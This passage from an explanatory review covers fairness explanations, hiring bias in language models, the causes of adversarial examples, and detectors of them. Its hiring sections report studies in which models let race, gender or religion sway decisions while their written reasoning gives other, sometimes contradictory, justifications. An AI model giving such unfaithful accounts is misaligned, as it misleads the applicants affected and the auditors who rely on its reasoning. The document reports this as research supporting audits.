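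The other version of SHAP, which fills in only values consistent with the features present, would give group membership a score if somebody added it to the data. Knowing only that an applicant belongs to group A lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0.2, a change of −0.3. Once the district is known, also knowing the group doesn't change the expected output. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives the group −0.15 and the district −0.35. The group's score reflects the gap in approval rates, but calculating it requires a record of people's groups, and anyone with that record can compare the rates directly.

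Once that comparison has exposed a gap, an explanation can show which features contribute to it. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) applies Shapley values to the gap, so that v(S) becomes the difference between the groups' average outputs when only the features in S are known. In the example, the district accounts for all 60 percentage points. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues did a similar calculation for men and women in a census dataset on income, using Shapley values and four related rules for dividing credit. Under most of these rules, age and weekly working hours counted against women, while marital status counted against men.

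Such a breakdown can help people decide what to change. If income helps both sexes but helps men more, giving it less weight narrows the gap by lowering approval rates for both, whereas giving less weight to marital status would raise women's approval rate if that feature helps men and hurts women. Contributions in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a model with equal approval rates may still contain features that favour one group. The calculation doesn't show whether a feature such as working hours is a legitimate reason for a decision.

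### Whether people notice a proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help people recognise direct and indirect bias. In the study, 350 people predicted which applicants would repay a small loan on time, with advice from a deliberately biased model. The model predicted timely repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, a ratio of 0.67. Under US anti-discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. One version of the model used gender directly, while the other used the applicant's university, with women's colleges as a proxy for gender. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

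Participants were better at recognising that the model was unfair when the chart included gender. A chart that included the university instead had no significant effect on how fair they thought the model was. People who saw either kind of chart approved fewer women than people who saw none, so noticing the bias was evidently not enough to stop them from following it.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model had failed the 0.8 test, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. Participants who had been dealing with the proxy and received both pieces of information were more likely to call the model unfair. Their decisions also improved if they had charts, but did not become significantly fairer without them. The researchers had not mentioned fairness before this point, so the reminder may account for some of the improvement. Still, the result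 fits the district example, in which an explanation becomes useful once somebody supplies the missing facts about groups.

### Hiring decisions by language models

A language model reads names, colleges and hobbies as ordinary text, so a developer cannot remove these signals of race and gender by deleting a column. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first tested models on simple hiring tasks in which only such signals varied. When instructed not to discriminate, the models showed almost no bias.

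The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Although the prompts still included an instruction not to discriminate, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. Where gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. In one setting, asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective.

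Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither check found a justification that mentioned race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which changing the demographic signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. Its reasoning did not acknowledge the signal in any of these cases, so a recruiter who read it would have seen only ordinary reasons for accepting or rejecting the candidate.

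With open models, the researchers could look for race and gender in the activations. They recorded the average activations for texts about two groups, such as Black and White people, took the difference, and adjusted it for how much each unit normally varies. This gave a direction u of length 1. They then found the midpoint b between the two groups' averages along u, and replaced each activation v with

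v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8), v = (2, 1) and b = 0.5, then v · u = 2. The formula subtracts 1.5u from v to give v′ = (1.1, −0.2), whose component along u is at the midpoint, 0.5. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer and at every position in the text.

The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3. The edit also worked on anonymised résumés that signalled race only through a college's alumni network. The researchers had derived the race direction from separate texts, so the edit's effect here is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college, and not just prestige or region.

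An auditor can learn much more about the cause of the bias from this intervention than from the written reasoning. But the auditor needs access to the model's activations and must choose which attribute to look for, and the intervention does not show an individual applicant whether race affected the result.

### Searching for biases that models do not mention

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of attributes. Their program shows a language model 30 applications and asks it to propose features that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. For each feature, a language model rewrites many applications in two ways, once adding or strengthening the feature and once removing it. The model being tested decides on both versions, reasoning in writing each time.

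Pairs with the same decision provide no evidence of an effect, so the program tests whether significantly more of the remaining pairs change in one direction than the other. It divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features tested, because testing many features would otherwise produce false alarms. Another language model then checks the tested model's reasoning, and the program drops any feature cited as a factor in more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed. The remaining features influence the decisions but are rarely cited in the reasoning.

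The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models had an unmentioned bias towards women, and five had one towards people with Black-sounding names. These effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. The program also found influences that a standard audit of race and gender would miss. Two versions of Gemma 3 approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 points more often when the application was in formal language. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish by 4.0 points, although Spanish was not in the job description.

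Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religious affiliation, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one response and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. Someone who read either response alone would have found it reasonable.

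To test the program, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply particular biases and either hide or state them. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. It can only find features that the first language model proposes. The two versions of an application may also differ in more than the intended feature, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed features for this reason.

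Whether a response mentions an influence also does not show whether that influence is fair. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned biases partly because its responses discussed demographics so often. One race-related feature was mentioned in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok's responses sometimes presented an applicant's background as an argument for admission.

### Removing gender from a classifier

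An earlier experiment started from a model's internal features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to build a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, which came from *Bias in Bios*, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession.

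The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find 67 features that influenced the model's answers. They examined the texts that activated each feature, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and switched those off. They called the method SHIFT. The table shows the results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The second column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, with "nurse" counting as female, so 50% means no relation. The third shows the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession, such as male nurses.

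| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repair worked almost as well as training on balanced data, although the researchers used no balanced data and did not have to specify in advance that gender was the problem. However, features for feminine language are easy to recognise, and a subtler proxy might look like a legitimate part of the task. The researchers gave up on a version that used individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a faster method that matches or slightly exceeds SHIFT's accuracy on the same task in three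 language models.

### Changing only the name

An auditor who suspects discrimination by race or sex can test for it without explaining the model's decisions, by changing the name on an application and running the model again. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 language models and 24,024 pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

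For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, only the White-named candidate got an interview in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs. If b and c are these two counts, McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, computes

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the result is about 186, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, although only one model represents the older generation.

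*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of test with feature attributions, using models that detect hate speech. The study measured unfairness by replacing words for one group with words for others and recording how far the model's probability moved. For example, if the model assigned a comment about Muslims a 70% probability of being toxic, and the versions about Christians and Jews averaged 45%, the unfairness would be 25 percentage points.

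The better attribution methods were good at flagging individual predictions with this problem. In one test on comments that mentioned race, the researchers split the predictions into two halves by the score a gradient-based method gave the group words. Swapping those words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 points in the high-scoring half and 0.09 points in the low-scoring half.

No attribution method consistently matched simple word swapping at picking the fairest of several models. The comparison favours swapping because the researchers also used it to define fairness. Even so, an auditor who can swap the words and rerun the model has little reason to use attributions for them, which often take more computation. Attributions are more useful when nobody knows which words to swap.

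Swap tests can also mislead when the two versions differ in more than gender. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five language models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Each model did this in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But much of this gap came from how the versions described the candidates, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the descriptions were identical, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role.

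The form of the question can also make a model appear to discriminate. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, the models mostly chose whichever came first, but applicants from some backgrounds had a selection ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo applicants. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

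A swap test also cannot find a proxy that stays the same when the name changes. In the district example, changing an applicant's group from A to B would have no effect, and the group's attribution is likewise zero. The problem would show up only in the approval rates by group.

Those rates matter more when the lender supplies the explanations, because the lender can make a biased model's explanations look harmless. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that auditors cannot reliably certify a model as fair from post hoc explanations if they can see only its inputs and outputs. An outside auditor would therefore do better to ask for decisions broken down by group, and permission to run the model on altered applications, than for explanations alone.

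## Why can a tiny perturbation change a decision, and is it noise?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also promised that interpretability would highlight adversarial perturbations, the small changes an attacker chooses in order to alter a network's output. A perturbation can show up in an explanation only if it changes something the explanation measures, so it helps to know how perturbations work. Researchers have argued about how they work for more than a decade, and several of their accounts are probably right, each for different perturbations.

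### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues, who altered an image of a panda so that a network classified it as a gibbon, argued in 2014 that tiny perturbations can change a decision because deep networks behave too much like weighted sums. Earlier explanations had proposed nearly the opposite cause, the networks' extreme non-linearity.

Take a model whose score is w·x, a weighted sum of n inputs. A perturbation η adds w·η to the score. If no input may move by more than ε, the attacker does the most damage by moving every input by exactly ε, with the sign that pushes the score the wrong way. If the weights have an average size of m, the score shifts by

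ε·m·n

A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Suppose a score above zero means "dog" and the picture scores 0.6. If the average size of a weight is 0.01 and each pixel changes by 0.01, on a scale from black (0) to white (1), in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1. The altered picture scores −0.4 and is no longer classified as a dog, although each pixel has changed by only a hundredth of its range.

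Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each of the 10,000 pixels moves up or down by 0.01 at random, each pixel contributes +0.0001 or −0.0001, and these contributions mostly cancel. The typical total is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's total. The gap widens as the number of pixels, n, increases, because the attacker's total grows with n and the random total only with √n.

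Natural corruption, such as fog, blur or a dirty lens, differs from both random noise and an attack. It affects neighbouring pixels in related ways, so its effects need not cancel, but nobody chose it to fool the network. A lamp that brightens every pixel by 0.01 shifts the score by 0.01 times the sum of the weights. That is zero if the positive and negative weights balance, and 1 if they are all positive. A network that handles random speckle well may therefore still fail in fog or against an attacker.

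Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise did little to protect a network against adversarial examples. Their network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel reduced the error rate only to 86.2%. Adversarial training, which keeps generating new adversarial examples against the network as it learns, reduced it to 17.9%.

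### What an explanation of the altered picture would show

The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights, so a gradient explanation is identical before and after the attack. Gradient times input gives pixel i a score of wᵢxᵢ, which the attack changes by about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A mid-grey pixel with an average weight had a score of about 0.005 before the attack, so the change is around 2%. Integrated gradients and SHAP change by the same amount, because for a weighted sum they differ from gradient times input only by a constant for each pixel. The 10,000 changes add up to 1, but that total is the change in the model's output, which the user can see without an explanation.

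An attack concentrated on a few pixels leaves a clearer trace. Changing 200 pixels by 0.5 each also shifts the score by 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1. Each of those pixels' attributions then changes by 0.005, as much as a mid-grey pixel's entire attribution, so a compact patch could stand out on a saliency map. If the attack is spread thinly across many pixels, any detectable trace has to come from the network's non-linearity, which allows the gradient to change between the original and altered pictures.

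Many real networks have this non-linearity because they are made of flat tiles with different slopes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many tiles. Lines in the direction of Goodfellow and colleagues' attack tended to cross more tiles than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this contradicts the linear account, which treats the network as one weighted sum around each picture. A weaker version of that account could still hold, because neighbouring tiles may have similar slopes. An attack that uses only the gradient at the starting point would be unlikely to work so often if that gradient were a poor guide.

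*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) raised another objection to the linear account. According to Freiesleben's *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), it showed that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples, and attributed them to decision boundaries that tilt until they pass close to the data. The linear account also does not explain why a network would give weight to so many faint patterns.

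### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that the faint patterns help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y·f(x) ] > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker, restricted to small changes δ, can reverse this relationship on average:

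E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] < 0

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. To show that non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled the picture as that class. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on clean photographs with their true labels.

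The wrong classes were chosen either at random or by a fixed rule that, for example, labelled every dog a "frog". The experiment was repeated on a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

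The most informative result is in the last row, where the network's accuracy was far above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. If it had learned from what people see, it would have called clean dogs "frog" and got almost everything wrong. The patterns that the attack added to pictures of dogs must therefore also occur in real pictures of frogs. This also explains why many adversarial examples fool networks other than the one they were made for, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar patterns.

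Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. The interpretation needs some qualification, because Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that visible features had leaked faintly into the random version's perturbations and could account for at least 23.5 of its 88 percentage points of accuracy. Leakage is a less likely explanation for the fixed-rule version, in which the visible features of the original pictures all point to the wrong answer.

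### Perturbations that work on only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain no such patterns. The method looks for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained on the same pictures from different random starts, still classify the picture correctly. These perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a fresh network only 0.8% of the time, whereas a standard attack fooled a fresh network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran gave the perturbed pictures false labels and trained a network on them, it scored 2.5% on clean photographs because it had learned to link those labels to what the pictures visibly showed.

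Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns to exploit, in which a network distinguishes nearly black pictures from nearly white ones. A network trained until it had memorised some wrong labels in the training data changed its answer on almost every test picture when pixel values changed by 0.01, although a simple rule could withstand changes of 0.9. Stopping the training early produced a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that the ones that do would remain after the bugs were fixed.

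Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They trained four copies of a network from different random starts and checked whether a perturbation that fooled the original also changed the copies' average output. If that output moved by less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean pictures of the two classes, they classed the perturbation as probably a bug of the original network. This was true of 64.3% of successful attacks when pixels could change by up to 1/255, about the smallest step in an image file, but only 0.2% when they could change by up to 8/255. Small attacks therefore mostly exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones alter features that other networks also use.

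The two kinds also behave differently after further changes to the picture. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label, but 85.7% of those built as bugs returned to the original label. The network's error curves sharply around bugs, while around ordinary examples it curves about as much as it does around natural pictures. Gradient explanations would therefore probably be less stable around a bug. A perturbation that adds predictive patterns might leave an explanation much like that of a natural picture.

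### Concepts that share units

Two recent papers place the cause inside the network, and both start from superposition. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has units, using directions that overlap, so activating one concept slightly changes the activation of others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this interference.

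Suppose a network has to decide which of four classes has the most evidence, but has only two units. It stores the classes as the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). An input with evidence of 0.6 for class 1, 0.5 for class 2 and none for the others gives the activations (0.6, 0.5), so class 1 wins. Now change the evidence to 0.56, 0.54, 0.04 and 0. Class 1 still has the most, but the 0.04 for class 3 points the opposite way and cancels part of it:

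0.56·(1, 0) + 0.54·(0, 1) + 0.04·(−1, 0) = (0.52, 0.54)

The network now answers "class 2". With a separate unit for each class, it would have read 0.56 against 0.54 and been right.

In small networks of this kind, a standard attack found almost the same directions that this geometry predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attack attempts failed. Attacks made for one network also worked on another 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced both networks into the same arrangement, and 5% of the time when nothing did.

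The evidence from photographs is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues compressed the last layer of a ten-class image classifier into two dimensions. The interference they predicted correlated at 0.89 with the attacks' effects on classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the classifier's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that interference is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

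Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that interference may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They found that adversarial training reduced superposition in small networks. In an ordinary image classifier, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions more accurately, which is only an indirect sign of less superposition. They could not directly change the classifier's superposition to test whether its robustness changed, so the claim about real networks is still mostly conjecture.

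These accounts can be compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks learned something useful from the relabelled pictures because the attacks had activated combinations of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues instead locate the weakness in how each network stores a feature, so the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another.

### Regions far larger than the human concept

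Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the inputs instead of the network's interior. For each class, they consider the set of all possible pictures to which a network gives a probability above 90%. They sample it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is that confident. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill from the variances λ along the samples' main directions:

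dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The dimension is 3 when three variances are equal, and about 1 when one is much larger than the others. Each CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10, while an ordinary network's samples had a dimension of about 3,060. The network therefore classifies a vast number of pictures as cats with high confidence, and nearly all of them look like static to a person. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog is likely to be close to it.

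Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension. Even the most robust network's regions had about 250 dimensions, and its samples began to look like real animals only in the classes with the lowest dimensions, such as horse, dog and deer. This pattern fits the account but does not show which way the causation runs. The sampling method may also produce part of the result. Each search starts from random noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, so the samples will be widely scattered whenever a confident region lies near every point.

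### Noise for whom?

An adversarial perturbation is chosen deliberately, so it is not noise in the statistical sense. It may still be noise in the sense that it carries no information about the world, but the evidence on this is mixed. A new network learned a good deal about clean photographs from the perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues, but nothing from Nakkiran's. Both kinds look like faint static to a person, so the appearance of noise mainly reflects the limits of human sight.

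Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". They argue that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label as well. The line between what people can and cannot perceive may also be less sharp than it seems. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites experiments with two kinds of adversarial image in which people matched the machine's labels more often than expected by chance.

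That paper also raises the question of whether these patterns are real aspects of the world or artefacts. Accuracy on clean test pictures cannot settle this, because either kind of pattern would help a network on test data from the same collection. The source tag on the horse photographs, for example, predicted the label but is not a feature of horses. A faint texture could come from an animal's fur or from how people collected and compressed the pictures.

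Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on patterns people cannot see, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They warn that methods that force explanations to look sensible hide features the network uses. A speckled saliency map may therefore show what a network is sensitive to more accurately than a cleaner one.

### The same search produces explanations and attacks

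A counterfactual explanation is also a small change that alters the decision. Freiesleben writes both problems as one search for a new input x′:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y)

Here d measures how far the input has moved, d′ measures how far the output is from the desired result y, and λ sets the weight of d′ relative to d. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) calls it an apparent paradox that formally equivalent procedures produce an explanation in one case and a mystifying error in the other. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their solutions can otherwise be.

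Freiesleben proposes two differences between adversarial examples and counterfactuals. An adversarial example must be misclassified, which a counterfactual need not be, and it only has to be close to the original input, not as close as possible, as a counterfactual should be. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that they would have been approved with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer loan. The applicant might instead discover that claiming two more pets on the form also leads to approval. That change fools the model because the number of pets has no bearing on whether the applicant will repay.

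*Counterfactual Training* (2026) rejects misclassification as the dividing line and uses the size of the change instead. Size is easier to apply, because we may not know whether an applicant with a higher salary would repay. But size alone gives odd results, since one extra unit of income at a lender's cut-off reverses the decision without causing an error. Misclassification seems the better criterion wherever the right answer is known.

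Adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations also have different aims. According to the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), attackers often push an input far past the decision boundary to get a confident error, and rarely care whether the new input is realistic or a person could act on it.

For photographs, counterfactuals and adversarial examples are hard to separate. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, report that standard gradient-based searches for counterfactual images tend to produce adversarial examples. They instead search along a low-dimensional surface that represents realistic images, so that the result shows a change people can see. But a much smaller, invisible change may also reverse the decision, so images closer to the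 original than the realistic counterfactual won't necessarily get the original decision.

### Why robust networks have more readable gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that adversarial training made their network's weights more localised and easier to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the gradients of robust classifiers tend to be readable too. They use a model with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves around opposite averages, μ and −μ.

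Let the inputs have two independent features, with μ = (1, 0.1) and variances of 1 and 0.01. Both features are equally predictive, because each average is one standard deviation from zero. The best classifier divides each average by its variance to get the weight:

w = (1/1, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10)

The gradient therefore points almost entirely along the second feature, although the classes visibly differ mostly in the first. It makes an angle of about 79 degrees with the line joining the two class averages. An attacker can move the second feature from one class's average to the other's by changing it by 0.2, while the same change in the first feature covers a tenth of the distance between its averages.

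Adversarial training makes the classifier act as though every feature were noisier than it is. For small attacks, Ilyas and colleagues prove that a variance s becomes

s/2 + t + √(t·s + s²/4)

where t is zero without an attacker and tends to grow with the attacker's strength. With t = 0.1, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights about (0.84, 0.73). The angle shrinks to about 35 degrees. The gradient now points more nearly from one typical member of a class to a typical member of the other, which in a photograph is a change that a person could recognise.

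Gorton and Lewis attribute the readability to reduced superposition, since a unit that stands for one concept is easier to interpret than one that stands for several. The two reasons are compatible, and both imply that training has changed what the network computes. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%. The clearer gradients describe the new network and do not explain the decisions of the original, which was more accurate on clean pictures.

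## Can explanations detect adversarial inputs?

People usually cannot see an adversarial perturbation, so software has to detect it. Most explanation-based detectors share one design. The developer collects inputs that the network classifies correctly, computes an explanation for each, and records what explanations for each class normally look like. The detector then compares each new input's explanation with the normal ones for the predicted class and flags the input if the difference is too large.

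In a simple version, aᵢ is the new input's attribution for feature i, and mᵢ and sᵢ are the average and standard deviation of that attribution among normal inputs of the predicted class. The detector computes

D = Σᵢ ((aᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ)²

Suppose pictures of cats have average attributions of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for three features, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new "cat" with attributions of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has D = 2, which is unremarkable, while one with (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) has D = 62. The developer sets the alarm threshold so that only a small share of normal inputs, say 5%, exceed it and cause false alarms.

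An attack that slightly changes thousands of pixels shows up in the pixels' attributions only if the network is non-linear. Detectors therefore either rely on that non-linearity or use attributions for a later layer, where many small changes can add up.

### SHAP signatures

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, built a detector that computes SHAP values for the units in a classifier's second-to-last layer, one for each combination of unit and class. For CIFAR-10, the layer had 64 units and there were ten classes, so each picture got a "signature" of 640 numbers. They then trained a second neural network to distinguish the signatures of normal pictures from those of adversarial examples made with a variety of attacks.

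The detector reached an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When the researchers left one attack out of the training data and tested on it, the figures were 0.965 and 0.973, so the detector had not just memorised the attacks in its training data.

In one example, an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat. The altered picture's signature had some parts typical of cars and others typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues speculate that the parts typical of cats came from robust features, which a small perturbation cannot change.

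It is unclear how much SHAP contributed to these results. The units in this layer feed the class scores through a weighted sum, so a unit's SHAP value for a class score is just a fixed weight times the difference between the unit's activation and its average activation. A detector trained on the activations might have done as well, but the researchers did not test one.

### Adding noise to the input

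Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, compare an input with a noisy copy of itself. Let Z(x) be the list of class scores for an input x, IG(x) its integrated gradients, and x′ the same input with random noise added. PASA measures how far each list moves, adding up the absolute changes:

δ₁ = ‖Z(x′) − Z(x)‖₁

δ₂ = ‖IG(x′) − IG(x)‖₁

The researchers compute both distances for 5,000 normal inputs and set thresholds that give a chosen rate of false alarms. An input raises an alarm if either distance is outside its normal range. The thresholds come from normal inputs alone, but the researchers chose the amount of noise by checking which level best detected adversarial examples, so the method's design is not fully independent of particular attacks.

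Adversarial handwritten digits were less stable under noise than normal ones, as one might expect, but for colour photographs, noise changed the scores and attributions of normal pictures more than those of adversarial ones. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that normal photographs lie close to decision boundaries, while attacks push a picture far into a region where a little noise makes no difference.

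Across all the attacks, PASA's average AUROC was 0.93 for one CIFAR-10 network and 0.79 for a network of the same family on ImageNet. The best of four competing detectors averaged 0.79 and 0.47, respectively. Results differed greatly between attacks. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that PASA caught when the researchers set its thresholds for 1% false alarms. FGSM is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, BIM and PGD take many smaller steps, and C&W searches for a perturbation just large enough to change the decision.

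| Attack and largest change per pixel | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 22.6% | 3.9% |
| FGSM, 64/255 | 100% | 55.1% |
| BIM, 8/255 | 3.2% | 14.7% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 12.8% | 99.1% |
| PGD, 64/255 | 100% | 100% |
| C&W, 0.15 | 82.2% | 75.2% |

PASA generally works better against larger perturbations, which people are also more likely to notice. When the attack limited the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.59.

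The researchers also tested the two distances separately. For a single-layer network, they derive that the integrated gradients change roughly in proportion to the output, so δ₂ would add little to δ₁. Results varied in deeper networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, δ₂ alone did almost as well as both together, while on another, δ₁ did better than δ₂. On ImageNet, the combination clearly beat either distance alone. The explanation therefore helps detection in some networks, but not all.

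### Masking words in a text

An attacker cannot change a word by a hundredth of its value, so attacks on text replace whole words or misspell them. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, detect such changes in four steps:

1. Rank the words by the size of the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to each word's internal representation.
2. Mask the 20 highest-ranked words, one at a time.
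3. After each masking, measure how far the representation of the whole text moves.
4. Pass the movements and the gradient scores, in the order of the words, to a small network trained to recognise altered texts.

They tested this on film reviews, business reviews and news articles, with two language models as classifiers and three attacks. Two of the attacks swap words for near-synonyms, and the third, DeepWordBug, alters characters. Half of the test texts were adversarial. Detection accuracy averaged 88.5% over the 18 combinations of text type, classifier and attack, and ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. A rival detector, which uses no explanation and instead measures how sharply the classifier's error rises around the input, averaged 85.7%. It did better against one of the synonym attacks on both kinds of review.

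As a control, Tuck and Verma masked 20 random words instead of the highest-ranked ones, and average accuracy fell by 11 points to 77.5%. Masking a word moved the representation of an adversarial text about twice as far as that of a normal one, even when the word was chosen at random. This instability therefore does not depend on the explanation, but the detector makes better use of it with gradients. The control also removed the gradient scores from the detector's input, so the drop in accuracy reflects the loss of both the better-chosen words and their scores.

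The detector mostly worked on attacks it had not seen in training. The main exception was the version trained on DeepWordBug, whose F1 score fell from 0.943 on that attack to 0.649 on the stronger of the two synonym attacks. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

### Traffic signs and network traffic

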